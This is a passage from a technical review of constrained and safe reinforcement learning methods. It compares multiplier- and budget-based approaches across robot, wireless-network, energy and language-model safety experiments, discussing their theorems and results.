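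SCARED also uses a multiplier, but only in training and never as an input to the policy. An ordinary Lagrangian would need one multiplier for every episode in a history. Moeini and colleagues use a single one and apply the cost penalty only to episodes that went over budget, so episodes within budget are not pushed to reduce their cost further. The episode with the highest cost determines the multiplier's update. The penalty resembles those of Jiang and colleagues, except that its weight can go up as well as down.

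Moeini and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of these updates, every fixed point is an optimal policy for the problem in which each episode's expected cost must stay within the budget. The main assumption is a zero duality gap, which seems reasonable because a series of K episodes is itself a CMDP with K constraints. But they leave open whether training converges to a fixed point, and individual episodes can exceed the budget even when their expected cost is within it. The practical algorithm may keep to the budget more strictly than the theorem requires, because it responds to the actual costs of episodes rather than their expected costs.

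On the grid and for two simulated robots without range sensors, the goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in the test. Two further environments had running robots with hidden speed limits. The agents had 50 episodes per task on the grid and 20 elsewhere. The results are averages over 100 different budgets, which ranged from 1 to 10 on the grid, 10 to 50 for the navigating robots and 0 to 5 for the runners.

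In all five environments, returns rose and costs fell as the history grew. Agents with larger budgets also collected more reward, and the highest episode cost stayed close to the budget. Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD), an imitation method trained on the learning histories of a Lagrangian algorithm, did reasonably well on the grid but responded inconsistently to changes in its budget.

These results show that a network can learn to use its remaining budget in layouts unlike those it trained on. It is less clear how reliably the network stays within that budget. Moeini and colleagues write that nearly all episodes did, but they give no violation rate. They plot average maximum costs, and an average can lie below the limit while some runs are well above it. They also never removed the budget from the inputs, so the effect of including it is hard to separate from the effect of the training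 penalty.

### Adding a multiplier that moves between episodes

A follow-up study, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), reports violation rates, though not for SCARED. Its method, A-Lag, builds on Safe AD, whose network already receives its remaining budget and a target return. A-Lag improves the histories that the network imitates and adds a multiplier at test time.

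The new histories come from a hand-designed teacher that explores according to its budget. On the grid, for example, it tries an untested move with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · (remaining budget / largest budget), so it explores less as the remaining budget shrinks. Starting budgets vary between histories. When Kwon and colleagues gave every history the largest budget instead, Safe AD's final return on the grid fell by 0.167 and its average cost rose by about 0.8. The network apparently handles small starting budgets badly when few of its training episodes begin with one.

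In A-Lag the multiplier is not an input. A second output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, and the agent samples from

probability of an action ∝ (original probability) · exp(−λĉ)

With λ = 0 this is the original policy, and a larger λ makes costly actions rarer. After each episode,

new λ = λ + η · (cost of the episode − budget) / (largest budget)

with the result kept between zero and a cap. The first episode always runs with λ = 0.

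Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, raising λ never raises the average predicted cost of the next action. They state that this does not guarantee that the agent meets its budget. A low-cost action now may lead to a high-cost situation later, and ĉ predicts the cost of only the next step.

The finite-time bound also limits the average cost. Because the step size equals the cap on λ, the average cost can exceed the budget by at most the largest budget divided by the number of episodes, as long as λ stays below the cap. That limit is 0.3 on the grid, 2.5 for the navigating robots and 1.5 for the runners. If λ hits the cap, the bound fails because the update then discards part of the excess cost.

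The averages turned out to be no problem. Mean costs were between about a third and a little over half of the mean budget. Many individual episodes went over budget all the same, as the percentages in this table show:

| Environment | Safe AD: mean cost (episodes over budget) | A-Lag with λ held at 0 | A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 3.85 (22.9%) | 3.64 (20.9%) | 3.45 (18.0%) |
| Point robot | 10.04 (13.9%) | 10.20 (13.9%) | 9.69 (13.7%) |
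| Car robot | 14.77 (20.7%) | 14.28 (20.1%) | 11.80 (16.4%) |
| HalfCheetah runner | 3.70 (12.3%) | 3.89 (18.2%) | 3.59 (15.8%) |
| Ant runner | 5.55 (35.6%) | 3.54 (21.0%) | 4.08 (18.4%) |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments. Its final return was also lower in four of them, by 5 to 7% on the grid and with the navigating robots, and by 18% with Ant.

The middle column uses the same trained network as A-Lag, with the multiplier switched off. Its policy trains on the same loss as Safe AD, so the first two columns may differ only through chance in training. For Ant, that difference accounts for the whole reduction in cost and nearly all of the lost return. Switching the multiplier on then raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08. Violations became rarer but larger, averaging about 12 units over budget for A-Lag and 6 for Safe AD.

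In the other four environments, the multiplier lowered costs, most clearly for the car robot. The effect is modest and depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of histories from a skilled teacher, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in 16 of 25 cases. On the grid, a constant multiplier chosen on training tasks performed nearly as well as the changing one, so some of the benefit may come from having a penalty rather than from adjusting it.

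Imitation is one likely reason that so many episodes still exceed the budget, even though the network receives the budget as input. On the training tasks, the teacher went over budget in 5 to 13% of episodes with its stronger controller and in up to 33% with its weaker one, and the network learned from both. The imitation loss also rewards copying the teacher's action, with no extra penalty for crossing the limit. SCARED's training does include such a penalty, but Kwon and colleagues left SCARED out of their comparison because it learns by interacting with the training environments, so nobody has yet compared the two methods.

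### A safety budget for generated text

A language model's reply is also an episode, written one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt and the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A separate cost model scores harmful content, and each cost reduces a safety budget by the same rule as in Sauté RL. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, steers the language model by searching through possible continuations, without changing the model's weights.

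The almost-sure guarantee also carries over from Sauté RL, under the same conditions. Costs must be non-negative, and the optimal policy must have a finite expected loss. The second condition is easier to meet when generating text than when controlling a robot subject to random disturbances, because the next state is the old text plus the chosen token. A policy with finite loss therefore exists whenever each prompt has at least one reply within budget, even if that reply is a refusal.

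InferenceGuard only approximates that policy. It generates up to 512 continuations of 32 tokens each, ranks them, keeps the best quarter and continues from there. A small network called a critic takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input, and predicts whether the finished reply will still be within budget and how helpful it will be. Continuations that the critic predicts are likely to exceed the budget get a large penalty. If none is acceptable, the system tries once more with different tokens, then continues with the best it has found.

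Ji and colleagues tested it with a budget of 10 on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions designed to test safety. All replies stayed within budget with Beaver-7B-v3, a model with safety training, and 91.04% did with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training. The theorem's guarantee of almost sure safety applies to an optimal policy, and the replies a user gets from a limited search can fall well short of it, as the other 9% of Alpaca's did. This is probably because the search can only choose among continuations that the language model generates, and for some prompts Alpaca may generate nothing safe.

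Ji and colleagues also tried adding the budget to two existing methods that pick one token at a time, but it made no difference. The budget had no influence on the choice of token until it ran out, and by then it was too late to stay within it. Tracking a budget helps only if the method also looks ahead, through either a value function learned in training or a search at test time. Versions of beam search and best-of-N sampling with a safety budget came closest to InferenceGuard, and both compare longer pieces of text before choosing one.

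InferenceGuard beat several methods that used a multiplier, but we can infer little about A-CRL from this, because those methods kept the multiplier at 5 for every prompt. A constant multiplier penalises cost even in replies that are well within budget, which made these methods needlessly cautious on harmless answers. It also can't respond when a particular reply begins to go wrong.

InferenceGuard searches over possible continuations, so it can score a harmful one and discard it before anyone reads it. A robot can't test its actions this way, so SCARED's agent learns the cost of hitting an obstacle only after the collision.

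### What the cost signal has to provide

The dual update needs only one number per constraint in each epoch, and that number can come at the end of the epoch. So A-Lag's multiplier would work even if the environment reported only the total cost of each episode. It can also handle costs that are sometimes negative, since it compares totals.

Tracking the remaining budget is not enough when costs arrive only at the end of an episode, because the budget stays at its full value until then and gives the policy nothing to act on. For this case, Ji and colleagues trained their critic on complete replies, five per prompt, to predict the outcome from an unfinished reply. The accuracy of its predictions is limited by those samples, which come from the unguided language model. Negative costs are also a problem, because limiting the total cost is then no longer equivalent to limiting the running total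 at every step.

Both inputs control only the measured cost. If a sensor registers only 90% of the true cost, an agent that stays within a budget of 10 may incur a true cost of 11.1, and a dual update will settle at an average true cost that is too high by the same proportion. InferenceGuard's results depend more on accurate measurement than the robot results do, because the simulator defines the cost in the robot experiments. The cost model that guided InferenceGuard's search also judged the finished replies, so a harmful reply that the model fails to recognise counts as safe in both the 91% and the 100% figures.

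## Training one policy for every multiplier value

A-CRL's theorem assumes that the agent follows a Lagrangian-maximising policy at every multiplier it encounters. In practice, one neural network must approximate all of these policies, and it is trained only on the multipliers its designers choose. Much of the later work on the method concerns how to choose them.

### How approximation error enters the guarantee

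NaderiAlizadeh, Eisen and Ribeiro made the first large application of the method in *State-Augmented Learnable Algorithms for Resource Management in Wireless Networks*, where they controlled transmit power in radio networks with up to 200 transmitter-receiver pairs. Their theorem replaces exact maximisers with a weaker condition, near-universality. A type of neural network is near-universal with degree ε if, for every channel state H, some setting of its weights gives

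average over λ of |p(H, λ) − p⋆(H, λ)| ≤ ε

Here p(H, λ) is the list of powers the neural network chooses, p⋆(H, λ) is the list an exact maximiser would choose, and |·| is the largest difference for any one transmitter. The average uses the same multiplier distribution as training.

Suppose that a change of one unit in the powers changes the users' rates by at most M, that there are m constraints, and that no surplus exceeds G in size. The expected long-run utility is then at least

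P⋆ − mηG²/2 − Mε

The middle term is A-CRL's usual loss, with a factor of m because each surplus is bounded separately. The last term comes from imperfect imitation, and a smaller step size does not reduce it.

The theorem also states that the constraints hold with probability one, with no error term. The printed condition is too weak to guarantee this. In the earlier two-armed bandit, the agent must choose the second arm at least 70% of the time. If training draws λ only from values between 0 and 1, the exact maximiser chooses the first arm throughout that range, so a neural network that chooses the first arm at every λ has ε = 0. But in operation this network never collects any constraint reward, so its multiplier rises by 0.7η per epoch forever. Its ε does not reflect this failure because training included no multipliers above 1, where the network should have switched to the second arm.

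Uslu and colleagues (2025) fix this by averaging over the multipliers that dual updates would produce with exact maximisers. In the bandit, those multipliers are often above 1, so the faulty neural network would no longer pass. A smaller gap remains, because an imperfect policy can lead to multipliers that exact maximisers would never produce.

The reward bound is also very loose at the settings of the 2022 experiments. With 200 users, a step size of 20 and a G of at least 0.6, the middle term allows a loss of 720 in the total rate, or 3.6 per user, which is six times the minimum rate each user is supposed to get. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the good results in those experiments.

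### One input per constraint

The monitoring example has two multipliers, but power control has one for every receiver. Two papers on packet routing use even more, with one for each combination of node and flow, where a flow is a stream of packets with the same destination. *Learning State-Augmented Policies for Information Routing in Communication Networks* (Das, NaderiAlizadeh and Ribeiro, 2023) covers links of fixed capacity, and *Opportunistic Routing in Wireless Communications via Learnable State-Augmented Policies* (Das, Panda and NaderiAlizadeh, 2025) covers radio broadcasts that several neighbours may pick up and forward. With 50 nodes and ten flows, either policy would have about 500 multipliers among its inputs.

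No training set can cover so many dimensions, since even ten levels for each of 100 multipliers give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. All of these applications therefore use graph neural networks, which apply the same small function at every node to the multipliers of that node and its neighbours, so the number of weights does not depend on the number of users. In the power-control experiments, a neural network trained on 50 pairs gave users in networks of 200 pairs similar rates to one trained on 200 pairs, as long as the density of users stayed the same. The transfer was less successful when the density also changed.

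Even with shared weights, the designer must choose which multipliers to train on. NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues drew each one uniformly between 0 and 1, which differs in two ways from how multipliers arise in operation.

Multipliers during execution can go well beyond the range used in training. A receiver that gets no data in the first five steps falls short by 0.6, and with a step size of 20 its multiplier jumps from 0 to 12. The policy still did far better for the worst-served users than the baselines, so it must have coped with such multipliers. This may be easier in power control, because once a transmitter is at full power, the policy has nothing more to learn about larger multipliers. The bandit shows that in other problems a policy can do worse outside its training range.

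Uniformly sampled multipliers also differ from the optimal ones in their pattern. Most receivers meet their minimum rate easily, so most of the optimal multipliers are zero and a few are large. If ten of 100 receivers struggle to meet their minimum rate, about 90 multipliers should be close to zero. Uniform sampling puts only about ten of the 100 below 0.1 and has a negligible chance of ever putting 90 there. The graph structure reduces the effect of this mismatch, because a node responds mainly to its own neighbourhood, but most of the training is still on situations that hardly ever arise.

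### Multipliers from simulated runs

One remedy is to train on the multipliers that the dual update produces. Uslu, NaderiAlizadeh and colleagues (2022) tried an early version on networks of 12 pairs in *A State-Augmented Approach for Learning Optimal Resource Management Decisions in Wireless Networks*. They simulated the update during training, averaged the last five multipliers of each run, and used those averages as later training inputs. The starting distribution of multipliers still affected the final policy. Averaging the multipliers at the end of a run also removes their swings around λ⋆, which the agent has to respond to when policies tie.

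The 2025 version begins training with uniformly drawn multipliers. After every second pass through the 128 training networks, the designers freeze the policy's weights, simulate 40 dual updates on each network, and add the multipliers from the whole run to a buffer that holds 100 sets per network. Later training draws multipliers from this buffer. As the policy improves, the simulated runs become more like real ones. The simulations add little computation, because they need no gradient calculations and designers would run similar checks anyway.

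A second neural network predicts where the multipliers should start. Its input is the rate each receiver would get if every transmitter used full power, which takes one calculation. Receivers with low rates in that situation tend to need large multipliers. Its training target is the average multiplier in the buffer, which Uslu and colleagues justify with a bound on the dual function at the expected average of K multipliers:

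d(average λ) − D⋆ ≤ ηS²/2 + |λ₀ − λ⋆|²/(2ηK)

S² bounds the average squared length of the surplus vector, and λ₀ is the multiplier's starting value. Halving the starting error cuts the last term to a quarter of its size, which matters most when the step size is small or the run is short.

Their comparison on 64 test networks separates the effect of the training distribution from that of the starting multipliers. Two versions trained on simulated runs, but one started its multipliers at zero and the other at the predicted values. With the predicted values, the rates of the worst-served receivers came within 5 to 10% of the minimum in roughly half the time. A third version, which used uniform sampling and started at zero, also raised the lowest rates gradually but noticeably reduced the total rate, so the training distribution affected the policy's quality as well as its speed.

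The prediction became less useful as the step size grew, since large steps quickly correct a bad starting value. But large steps lowered the total rate, and a step size between 0.05 and 0.25 worked best. All of this assumes designers can simulate the networks where the policy will run. If real users are much worse placed than simulated ones, the buffer and the predicted starting values will be too low.

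### Sampling the target instead of the multiplier

Ko, Jeong and Hong (2026) use only one multiplier in *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*, but still found its training range hard to choose. Their method, ATTUNE, saves energy in a mobile network by switching off cells. A separate application, which may come from another vendor, balances the load by moving users between the remaining cells. Neither application has access to the other's settings. Service degradation is the share of users who have no coverage or get less than 80% of the data rate they need. The constraint requires its long-run average to stay below a limit of 3%, 5% or 10%.

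Multipliers for such different limits span more than a factor of ten, which makes it natural to draw log λ uniformly, but doing so samples levels of degradation unevenly. Suppose degradation falls from 13% to 3% as λ goes from 1 to 10, and from 3% to 2% as λ goes from 10 to 100. Half of the training samples would then cover only the drop from 3% to 2%. The share of samples near a given level of degradation is inversely proportional to how steeply degradation changes with log λ there, and that slope differs from one trained policy to the next.

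In each training episode, ATTUNE instead picks a target degradation level uniformly between 2.5% and 13%, looks up the multiplier that currently produces that level, adds random noise, and trains with the result. It then raises the target's entry in the lookup table if the measured degradation is above the target, and lowers it if the degradation is below.

Ko and colleagues compared specialised policies, each trained for a single limit, with policies trained using four ways of sampling multipliers. The specialised policies saved 21.1%, 25.4% and 32.0% of the energy at the three limits. The table gives each sampling method's difference from these savings, in percentage points at the same degradation, and how many of five training runs produced a policy that could reach that degradation.

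| How training draws λ | 3% limit | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| log λ uniform, from 0.4 to 15 | +0.92 (2 runs) | +0.53 (4 runs) | −0.24 (1 run) |
| log λ uniform, from 0.1 to 50 | −6.77 (4 runs) | −8.46 (4 runs) | −9.21 (5 runs) |
| log λ uniform, with a range that adapts | −0.36 (5 runs) | −1.13 (5 runs) | −0.44 (5 runs) |
| Target uniform (ATTUNE) | +0.07 (5 runs) | −0.32 (5 runs) | +0.23 (5 runs) |

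The narrow range produced good policies that often could not reach the required limit. The wide range reached it more often but lost up to a third of the energy saving, because only 28% of its samples fell between 3% and 10% degradation, and 51% were above 13%. Most of ATTUNE's advantage over the wide range comes from adapting the range. Its lead over the adaptive range in the third row is small, and Ko and colleagues do not claim it is statistically significant.

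Part of the damage from the wide range came through the load balancer. It does not receive the multiplier as input, but it trains alongside an energy saver that does, and so it adapts to extreme patterns of switched-off cells. When Ko and colleagues paired the narrow-range energy saver with the load balancer from the wide-range runs, the saving at the 5% limit fell by 3.0 points.

A table of this kind relies on different targets having different multipliers. In the bandit, every target strictly between 0 and 1 has the same optimal multiplier, so all the table's entries would drift towards 1. The policy would then train on multipliers on both sides of the jump only because of the added noise. ATTUNE's noise is fairly large, typically changing λ by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so it might be enough, but the experiments do not test this case.

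### What feedback adds

In operation, ATTUNE updates the multiplier once per cycle, where a cycle is a compressed day of 3,600 steps:

new log λ = log λ + 0.5 · (measured degradation − target)/target

It then keeps log λ within a range based on the final training table. Apart from the logarithm and the range limits, this is the usual dual update, and a similar bound on the average error holds while log λ stays away from those limits.

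The analysis behind ATTUNE assumes that degradation falls smoothly as λ rises. Each target the policy can achieve then has a fixed multiplier that meets it, so the updates are needed only because the table is approximate and conditions change.

A policy could take the threshold as input instead of the multiplier. Yao and co-authors introduced such a method, constraint-conditioned policy optimisation (CCPO), in 2023. As Ko and colleagues describe it, CCPO trains on a selection of thresholds, and the operator then enters the one they want. It needs no cost measurements during operation, which suits a robot without a cost sensor. But it has no way to correct a policy that delivers 6% degradation when the operator asks for 5%.

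Ko and colleagues built a threshold-conditioned policy for their own task and tested both inputs, each with and without feedback. With feedback, the threshold policy's input is lowered when measured degradation is too high. The table shows how many cases ended with average degradation within half a percentage point of the target.

| Test | Multiplier, fixed | Multiplier, updated | Threshold, fixed | Threshold, updated |
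|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications that trained together, three targets | 6 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 50, 75 or 100 users after training with 100 | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Applications from different training runs | 6 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Feedback mattered much more than the choice of input. The threshold was the better input in two of the three tests without feedback. With feedback, the two inputs performed almost equally, although the multiplier saved about half a percentage point more energy at the same degradation and kept degradation somewhat lower when there were too many users. The comparison used an adaptation of CCPO's idea with ATTUNE's training table, so it does not show how well CCPO works in its own setting.

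The two inputs would differ more in problems with ties. In the monitoring example, a policy that takes thresholds of 1/3 and 1/3 has to learn the coin-tossing policy or an equivalent, so training must already have solved primal recovery. A multiplier-augmented policy needs to learn only the four simple behaviours at the corners, and the multiplier updates mix them. The 2026 comparison cannot show this advantage because a fixed multiplier is enough for its task.

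The 20 pairs in the last row combine energy savers and load balancers from five training runs, so they are not 20 independent tests. All of them tracked a 5% target, but three exceeded it by at most 0.07 points. A target of 4.8% brought every pair below 5%. The older procedure of recalibrating each pair separately did a little better where it applied, with an energy saving of 26.0% at 4.5% degradation. ATTUNE saved 25.2% at about 5% degradation but needs no recalibration.

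ATTUNE's advantage is larger at light load. With 75 users instead of 100, it saved 40.7% of the energy, compared with 33.5% for the older fixed policy. With 50 users, the figures were 46.9% and 40.1%. ATTUNE saved more by switching off more cells, which raised degradation to 4.6% with 75 users and 4.1% with 50, under a limit of 5%. The fixed policy kept degradation below 1.6%, so an operator who wants better service than the limit requires might prefer it.

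Feedback could not prevent every constraint violation. With 125 or 150 users, every method exceeded the limit, even with all cells on. With 100 users, only 12 of 20 pairs met a 5% target when the energy saver had trained with 75 users and the load balancer with 100. Some of the energy savers needed a larger multiplier than their training had covered.

Adaptation was also slow. Degradation cannot be negative, so log λ can fall by at most 0.5 per cycle, however far below the target the network is. After a change in load, the median run took 18 to 19 cycles to get back on target, including ten cycles of measurement. When conditions changed every 20 cycles, only two of five runs were on target at the end of the period that followed a drop in load. If a cycle stands for a day, a load that varies between weekdays and weekends would change too quickly for these settings.

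### Agreeing on one multiplier

Some constraints cover many agents, such as a limit on the electricity that a whole district draws from the grid. A single multiplier is enough for such a constraint, but updating it requires knowing every building's consumption. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson avoid this in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* by giving each building its own copy of the multiplier. At every step, each building updates its copy as if its share of the limit c were c/N, where N is the number of buildings, and then moves the copy slightly towards the average of its neighbours' copies.

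Each building can draw power from the grid, use its battery or postpone demand. A second, local multiplier ensures that it eventually meets all its demand. The researchers trained two policies, one for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with twice the demand, sampling the shared multiplier between 0 and 15 and the local one between −25 and 25. Training took 27 minutes in total. They could use the same two policies for every group size because one building's actions do not affect another's battery or demand.

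In the main test, average grid use had to stay below 27% of peak demand. When neighbours exchanged information, their copies of the multiplier converged to a common value and the buildings met both constraints. Without the exchange, grid use still stayed below the limit, but postponed demand kept growing. A fair share of c/N is too small for a building with twice the demand, and without the exchange that building cannot use capacity the others leave unused. The multipliers of the two large buildings rose to 15, the edge of the training range, and stayed there. The buildings without the exchange also failed at limits of 30% and 40%, which were feasible with the exchange.

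To test whether fixed multipliers could work, the researchers trained 414 policies, each with its own fixed pair of multipliers. Only seven kept grid use below 27% and also kept postponed demand stable. This is good evidence that guessing the multipliers is unreliable, but weaker evidence that the policy needs them as an input, since an ordinary primal-dual learner would search for the multipliers instead of guessing them.

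Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also compared the neighbours' exchange with a central controller that updates one multiplier from everyone's consumption. With seven buildings and ten random seeds, costs were 0.086% higher without the controller, with a standard deviation of 0.075. Both versions used the same trained policies, so this gap measures the effect of decentralising coordination and doesn't show how far either version is from the constrained optimum. Both also drew about 44.9 kWh per step, well below the limit of 47.1, so a tighter limit would have been a harder test. The multipliers averaged 1.49 with the exchange and 2.11 with the controller, but this difference had almost no effect on what the buildings did.

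In groups of up to 1,000 buildings, computing time grew in proportion to the number of buildings, and their multipliers still converged to a common value. The cost comparison covered only the group of seven.

The theory bounds how far apart the copies can be. If ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly information spreads through the network, and σ how much the buildings' consumption differs, then after L rounds of exchange per update the disagreement is at most

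ησ · ρᴸ/(1 − ρᴸ)

With ρ = 0.9, the bound is 9ησ for one round and about 0.54ησ for ten. A further result adds Nε to the possible violation when each policy's grid use is within ε of an exact maximiser's at every multiplier. This condition is stricter than near-universality, which limits only an average. The added term is probably pessimistic because continued updates can correct part of the error.

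Those updates have their own weakness when some buildings have more neighbours than others. Averaging over neighbours preserves the sum of all the copies weighted by each building's number of neighbours, so the shared multiplier responds to consumption weighted in the same way, not to total consumption. Suppose one building is connected to three others that have no other neighbours. The central building has half of the total weight and each of the others has a sixth. If the central building draws 1 unit and the others draw 3 each, the weighted average is 2, but the true average is 2.5. With a limit of 2 per building, the multiplier would stay constant while the group used 25% too much. Dividing each building's update by its number of neighbours would fix this, but the printed algorithm does not do so. The slack in the seven-building test may have hidden the problem.

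### Where these methods have been tested

Most of these results come from simulated communication and power networks. The patrols described earlier used simulated robots. Das, Panda and NaderiAlizadeh also applied their routing method to wireless ad hoc test beds. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call for broader validation because their evidence comes mostly from one application.

Such networks suit the method because they run continuously and already measure their constraints. In power control, an epoch also gives a nearly unbiased estimate of a policy's long-run performance, even right after a switch. Ko and colleagues reset the simulated network at the start of every cycle, which removes any after-effects of the previous multiplier, but a real network would not reset between cycles.

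The standard benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, in which simulated robots run or navigate around hazards, usually have a single cost limit, so covering the range of multipliers should be easier than with 100 receivers. But a robot already moving fast when its multiplier rises cannot change its behaviour at once, and one episode may be too short for a later correction. None of the power-control, ATTUNE or smart-grid experiments tests a multiplier-augmented policy under those conditions. A useful benchmark study would give multiplier-augmented and threshold-conditioned policies the same training and feedback between episodes, and report both the average cost and the share of episodes over the limit.
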